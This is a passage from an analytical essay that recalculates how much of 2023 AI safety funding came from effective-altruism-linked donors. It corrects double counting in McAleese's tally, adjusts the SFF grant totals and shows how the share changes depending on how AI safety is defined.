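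The guess of $1 million is near the bottom of a range that runs from $220,000, which covers only academics with ties to EA, to $64 million, which includes academics without such ties. McAleese chose a low figure because EA funders seemed to pay for most of the academic groups working on AI safety. But *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* also cites an argument that universities contribute about as much to AI safety as EA does. On this argument, so many academics study related subjects, such as making AI systems more transparent or reliable, that even a small fraction of their work adds up to a lot.

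Adding all of the NSF money to McAleese's total for Open Philanthropy would probably count $5 million twice. NSF planned $10 million of grants in each of two years under its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million to the program and filed it under risks from advanced AI, the part of its database that McAleese's total comes from.

If NSF spread the $5 million evenly over the two years, $2.5 million of the $10 million for 2023 came from Open Philanthropy. Removing it lowers the academic figure from $11 million to $8.5 million and the overall total from $145.3 million to $142.8 million. If NSF spent all $5 million in 2023, removing it would lower the overall total to $140.3 million.

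The $20 million for company-sponsored grants combines the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund with OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants. Both began late in 2023, so the money belongs in a count of that year's commitments, but researchers can't have spent much of it by the end of the year. Tallinn also contributed to the AI Safety Fund, so treating the whole $20 million as outside money slightly understates the wide share.

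McAleese mentions one much larger sum but leaves it out of the summary of other sources. In April 2023 the UK government announced £100 million, then worth about $125 million, for a taskforce on advanced AI models. Adding it would nearly double the total, to about $268 million. Public money doesn't belong in a count of philanthropy, but most of the academic figure is public money too. Including the academic figure but not the taskforce money makes the EA-linked share look higher than it would in a consistent count of all funding.

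### Rechecking the money from SFF

The $30 million for SFF matters most to the gap between the narrow and wide tests, and it can be checked against SFF's grant lists. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists grants totaling about $20.5 million. For the second half of the year, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) reported $21.3 million, including $9.6 million through Lightspeed Grants. The two rounds total about $41.8 million, so McAleese counted roughly 72% of the money as AI safety.

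Some of the other grants are easy to exclude. In the first round, $1,159,000 went to a group that plans how to feed people after a global disaster, $1,241,000 to the forecasting site Manifold Markets, $700,000 to a laboratory team studying meiosis and $315,000 to an institute that promotes charter cities. In the second round, two biosecurity groups together got about $1.4 million and an election reform group got $96,000. Excluding only these grants leaves about $37 million. If all of that was for AI safety, Tallinn's contribution to the field was larger than McAleese estimated, and the narrow share of the money from funds and small donors falls from 62% to 57%.

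Some of SFF's money came from FLI rather than Tallinn. FLI supplied about $1.5 million in the second round, half of it for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. If FLI counts as outside EA, the wide share falls from 99% to 97%.

Tallinn also gave the LTFF about $760,000 through SFF and Lightspeed. If the LTFF spent two-thirds of that on AI safety, as McAleese assumes for its grants in general, about $500,000 is counted twice in the total. Removing the double count would change each share by less than one percentage point.

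### The share for 2023, calculated several ways

The next table uses McAleese's figures with the NSF correction, in millions of dollars. The rows for present harms use a range for the general foundations' spending, explained below.

| What the total includes | Wide test | Narrow test |
|---|---|---|
| Funds and small donors: 80.3 + 2 = 82.3 | 81.3 ÷ 82.3 = 99% | 51.3 ÷ 82.3 = 62% |
| The same, plus company-sponsored grants: 82.3 + 20 = 102.3 | 81.3 ÷ 102.3 = 79% | 51.3 ÷ 102.3 = 50% |
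| The same, plus academic research: 102.3 + 8.5 = 110.8 | 81.3 ÷ 110.8 = 73% | 51.3 ÷ 110.8 = 46% |
| The same, plus company safety teams: 110.8 + 32 = 142.8 | 81.3 ÷ 142.8 = 57% | 51.3 ÷ 142.8 = 36% |
| Funds, small donors and present harms, low: 82.3 + 30 = 112.3 | 81.3 ÷ 112.3 = 72% | 51.3 ÷ 112.3 = 46% |
| Funds, small donors and present harms, high: 82.3 + 100 = 182.3 | 81.3 ÷ 182.3 = 45% | 51.3 ÷ 182.3 = 28% |
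| Everything, with present harms high: 142.8 + 100 = 242.8 | 81.3 ÷ 242.8 = 33% | 51.3 ÷ 242.8 = 21% |

The double counting is an error, but it has little effect on the shares in the fourth row. They would be 56% and 35% without the NSF correction, and 58% and 37% if all of Open Philanthropy's $5 million had been paid out in 2023.

The 99% in the first row may be too high. The only money in that row from outside EA is the $1 million from other individuals, which McAleese gives as a probable minimum. If those donors gave $10 million, the wide share would be 89%. The 62% is more reliable because it depends mainly on two large figures from published grant lists, although Open Philanthropy's is probably too low. An extra $20 million from Open Philanthropy would raise the narrow share to 70%.

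The rows that include academic research and company teams show EA-linked donors' share of all the money for AI safety work, not just of philanthropy. That share is useful for judging whether one movement pays most of the people in the field. For a nonprofit looking for a second funder, the first or second row is more useful, because the money Google DeepMind spends on its own staff isn't available to nonprofits.

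Whether EA-linked donors supplied most of the wider total depends on the amount guessed for company teams. The wide share is 63% if that amount is $19 million and 49% if it is $54 million. The narrow share stays below half across this range, falling from 40% to 31%.

All of these figures count company money as non-EA, which is debatable for Anthropic. FTX had invested $500 million in the company, and Campos and Schiff name its head, Dario Amodei, as one of three people whose views increasingly shaped the movement against extreme AI risk from 2015. Counting the $15 million for Anthropic's safety team as EA-linked would raise the fourth row's wide share from 57% to 67%. But most of Anthropic's other investors, who also paid for that team, had no connection with EA.

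### Adding work on present harms

The broad definition of AI safety also includes work on present harms, and general foundations fund much of that work. Nobody has published a reliable total for 2023.

One reason is that few foundations label such grants as AI. *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (European AI & Society Fund, 2023) is based on interviews with 11 European foundations and public information on 32 others. Few used the words "artificial intelligence" in their programmes or strategy. Most of those interviewed described their focus as democracy. Grants to protect elections or migrants' rights may include work on AI without mentioning it in the title, so searching grant databases for "AI" would miss many of them.

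The best starting point is the $200 million that ten American foundations pledged in 2023. This looks like a running total, because Open Society Foundations described the money as already invested. The European AI & Society Fund dates American foundations' big push into the subject to around 2017. Spread over the seven years from 2017 to 2023, $200 million is about $29 million a year, which is the basis for the low figure of $30 million.

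The high figure of $100 million is the yearly average of the later Humanity AI pledge. Foundations probably spent less than that in 2023, before the coalition existed. Counting the entire $200 million in 2023 would reduce the wide share to 29% and the narrow share to 18%, but it would treat several years of grants as one year's spending.

Individual grants suggest that $30 million is a cautious minimum. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* (2023) reports that the Knight Foundation, which was not one of the ten, promised $30 million in May 2023 for an institute on ethical technology at Georgetown University. If commitments are counted, that grant alone reaches the minimum. The Chronicle also reports $26 million between 2017 and 2022 for a joint MIT and Harvard initiative on the ethics of AI, which seems to be the $27 million centre that Farquhar left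 out of the 2017 tally. Spread over those years, the $26 million comes to $4 million or $5 million a year, about half of Farquhar's forecast for the entire field in 2017.

Much of what foundations spend on AI should not count even under the broad definition, because it pays for developing or using AI rather than making it less harmful. The Chronicle describes $125 million from Eric and Wendy Schmidt for AI research, another $148 million from them to help postdoctoral fellows apply AI to science, and $40 million from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation to help nonprofits use AI.

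#### Why people draw the line in different places

Campos and Schiff distinguish the AI ethics community from the extreme-risk community. AI ethics grew out of older fields such as computing ethics and focuses on bias, transparency, power and inequality. The extreme-risk community focuses on catastrophes, such as an AI system escaping human control, and grew out of transhumanism, the rationalist movement and later EA. Campos and Schiff add that this description oversimplifies many of the people involved.

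The disagreement is partly about evidence. Researchers can measure harms that are already happening, such as an algorithm wrongly keeping people in prison, but not a catastrophe that hasn't occurred. Some people in AI ethics therefore consider worry about extinction overblown or even pseudoscientific, and think it distracts from real victims. Some people in AI safety reply that even a modest chance of extinction matters more than all the present harms combined. Someone who accepts the first argument has little reason to reserve the word "safety" for extreme risks, while someone who accepts the second may think that a total that includes work on present harms hides how little money goes to the most important problem.

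Campos and Schiff suggest that the two sides would do better to discuss four questions: which AI abilities to study, whether to focus on current or future effects, how much uncertainty to accept, and whether to concentrate on extreme risks or risks of every size. The same grant can be classified differently depending on the question. For instance, a study of how AI could spread false information in an election concerns a current effect, but it may also help people prepare for a much more powerful system that manipulates the public.

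The EA-linked share depends partly on whether AI safety includes work on AI's harm to marginalised groups, and old grievances make that harder to agree on. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 over the dangers of AI, some AI ethics researchers complained that he had not reacted the same way when Google pushed out their colleague Timnit Gebru. After leaving Google, Gebru founded an institute to study AI's harm to marginalised groups. The Chronicle reports that it raised $3.7 million from MacArthur, Ford, Kapor, Open Society and Rockefeller. None of them is an EA funder. The same article reports that Open Philanthropy provided most of the money for the Center for AI Safety, which warns of extinction from AI. Both nonprofits try to prevent harm from AI, so leaving Gebru's institute out of the field raises the EA-linked share without any change in donations.

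Groups working on extreme risks depend on Open Philanthropy just as much under the broad definition, even though the share is lower. A lab that studies how to control advanced AI cannot replace its main funder with a foundation that supports only workers' rights. Funding for groups that work on present harms is also concentrated. The European AI & Society Fund found that its grantees relied heavily on Open Society, Bosch and Luminate, especially for core costs, and that several worried about strategy reviews at some of these foundations.

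EA-linked donors also fund a little of this work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $178,000 from Tallinn in 2023 for AI Forensics, which investigates the algorithms of large technology platforms, and $75,000 in 2024 for the leading academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing. These grants are too small to change the broad share much.

### Which choices matter most

In the simplest count, EA-linked donors supply 99% of the money from funds and small donors under the wide test. The next table makes one change at a time to that count and ranks the changes by the most each could lower the share, using the estimates above.

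| Change | New share | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Add present harms ($30 million to $100 million) | 72% to 45% | 26 to 54 |
| Treat SFF's money as outside EA | 62% | 36 |
| Add company safety teams ($32 million) | 71% | 28 |
| Add company-sponsored grants ($20 million) | 79% | 19 |
| Add academic research ($8.5 million) | 90% | 9 |
| Treat FLI's part of the SFF money as outside EA | 97% | 2 |

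The order of the three largest effects is uncertain. Adding present harms lowers the share more than leaving out Tallinn only if the foundations spent more than about $48 million on them in 2023, which is well within the range. At $30 million, the low end, adding present harms lowers the share slightly less than adding the company teams. Adding the company teams, company grants and academic research together lowers the share by 42 percentage points, more than leaving out Tallinn does.

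Academic research ranks fifth only because McAleese chose a low estimate of $1 million. With the upper estimate of $64 million, adding universities would lower the share by 46 points. The ranking therefore depends as much on poor data as on definitions. Better grant records would settle how much Tallinn gave, but not how much of a computer science professor's time goes to AI safety.

The effects also overlap, so they cannot be added together. How Tallinn's $30 million is classified changes the share by 36 percentage points when the total is $82.3 million, but by only 21 points when counting companies and universities raises the total to $142.8 million.

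The ranking would differ in another year. How Tallinn is classified changes the 2025 share by only about six points. Whether to count work on present harms now matters more by comparison, since Humanity AI alone promised about three times as much a year as SFF gave in 2025.

### Does the definition guarantee the result?

Every figure in this field is open to the objection that it depends on how AI safety is defined. If the term means the work that EA funders support, a tally will find that those funders support most of it, and readers will learn very little about who pays to make AI safe.

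The way researchers built the tallies is good evidence for this objection. Farquhar's tally on AI Impacts relied on people in the field to identify AI safety projects, and left out people who worked on verification, auditing or transparency "for other reasons". If two researchers ran the same experiment, the tally could therefore count only the one who belonged to the right community. In McAleese's count for 2023, every large fund passes the wide test, so the wide share of the money from funds and small donors was bound to be close to 100%.

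The objection is weaker for the narrow test. Farquhar defined the field by its community, yet the narrow share calculated from that tally for 2016 was only 19%, because Elon Musk had supplied about twice as much as Open Philanthropy. The definition makes a high share more likely, but most of the money can still come from outside the community, and the narrow share was low in 2016 and rose later.

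#### Drawing the line by research topic

A better reply is to define the field by what people study, regardless of who funds it. A tally could include, for example, all research on what happens inside AI models, how to supervise systems more capable than people, and how to keep systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions. EA's share would then be measured against all funding for those subjects.

Robustness research, which tries to keep AI systems working safely in conditions unlike those they were trained on, is a useful test of this idea. A self-driving car has to handle a road accident it has never seen, and a far more capable system might have to keep following people's intentions in a situation nobody foresaw. Researchers can use some of the same mathematics for both problems.

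A funder can define safety research by topic without mentioning any community, as NSF did in its programme. Applicants had to state what safety meant for their system, explain why it mattered, and show how they would check it. NSF ruled out projects that made a system safer only as a side effect of making it more accurate. Its list of dangers included systems that competently pursue objectives nobody intended, which is one of the main worries of people concerned about extinction.

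In 2023 NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects, slightly more than it had planned. All of them meet the topic rule, but only some clearly fit the existential-risk definition.

| Project | Topic rule | Existential-risk definition |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical assurances for generative AI, "near and long term" (Harvard) | yes | yes |
| Detecting data unlike what a system was trained on (Wisconsin) | yes | possibly |
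| Checking text and other sequences that AI generates, including for bias (UCLA and Illinois) | yes | partly |
| Power systems during rare events (Virginia Tech and Berkeley) | yes | no |
| Stress tests for self-driving cars (Virginia) | yes | no |

If only two of the 11 projects count, they are worth about $2 million at the average grant size. Replacing NSF's $10 million with $2 million would raise the wide share of the full total only slightly, from 57% to roughly 59%.

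But a consistent topic rule would also have to count the much larger amount of similar research outside the programme. GovCIO Media reports that NSF funded more than $800 million of AI-related work in fiscal 2023, across about 500 projects, and lists trustworthy AI as one of four kinds of work NSF supports. If the four received equal amounts, trustworthy AI got about $200 million. Using that figure instead of the safety programme's $10 million would reduce the wide share of the full total to 24% and the narrow share to 15%. Counting even one announcement could change the shares, since NSF and its partners put $140 million in 2023 into seven research institutes whose aims included ethical and trustworthy AI.

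A loose topic rule no longer favours EA funders, but it includes research whose authors may not have been thinking about preventing a disaster. Robustness is also hard to define precisely, so two careful people could apply the same topic rule and get very different totals. NSF excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, while McAleese's examples of AI safety grants include $30,000 from the FTX Future Fund for prizes in adversarial robustness, which means resisting inputs designed to fool a system.

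The topic rule changes the share of philanthropy much less, because most of the research it adds is publicly funded. For example, Open Philanthropy supplied a quarter of the planned money for NSF's safety programme, which covers robustness, and the government supplied the rest. The EA-linked share was therefore 25% of the programme's planned funding but 100% of its known philanthropy.

The circularity objection would overturn the main result for philanthropy only if the tallies missed a large amount of private money for the same topics. Donors outside EA would need to have given about $80 million more in 2023 for the wide share to fall below half, or about $20 million more for the narrow share to do so. The missing $20 million could plausibly exist. If the Schmidts spread their $125 million for AI research over five years, the $25 million a year would bring the narrow share down to 48%. But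 all of it would have to count as safety research, and the Chronicle describes its purpose as speeding up scientific discovery.
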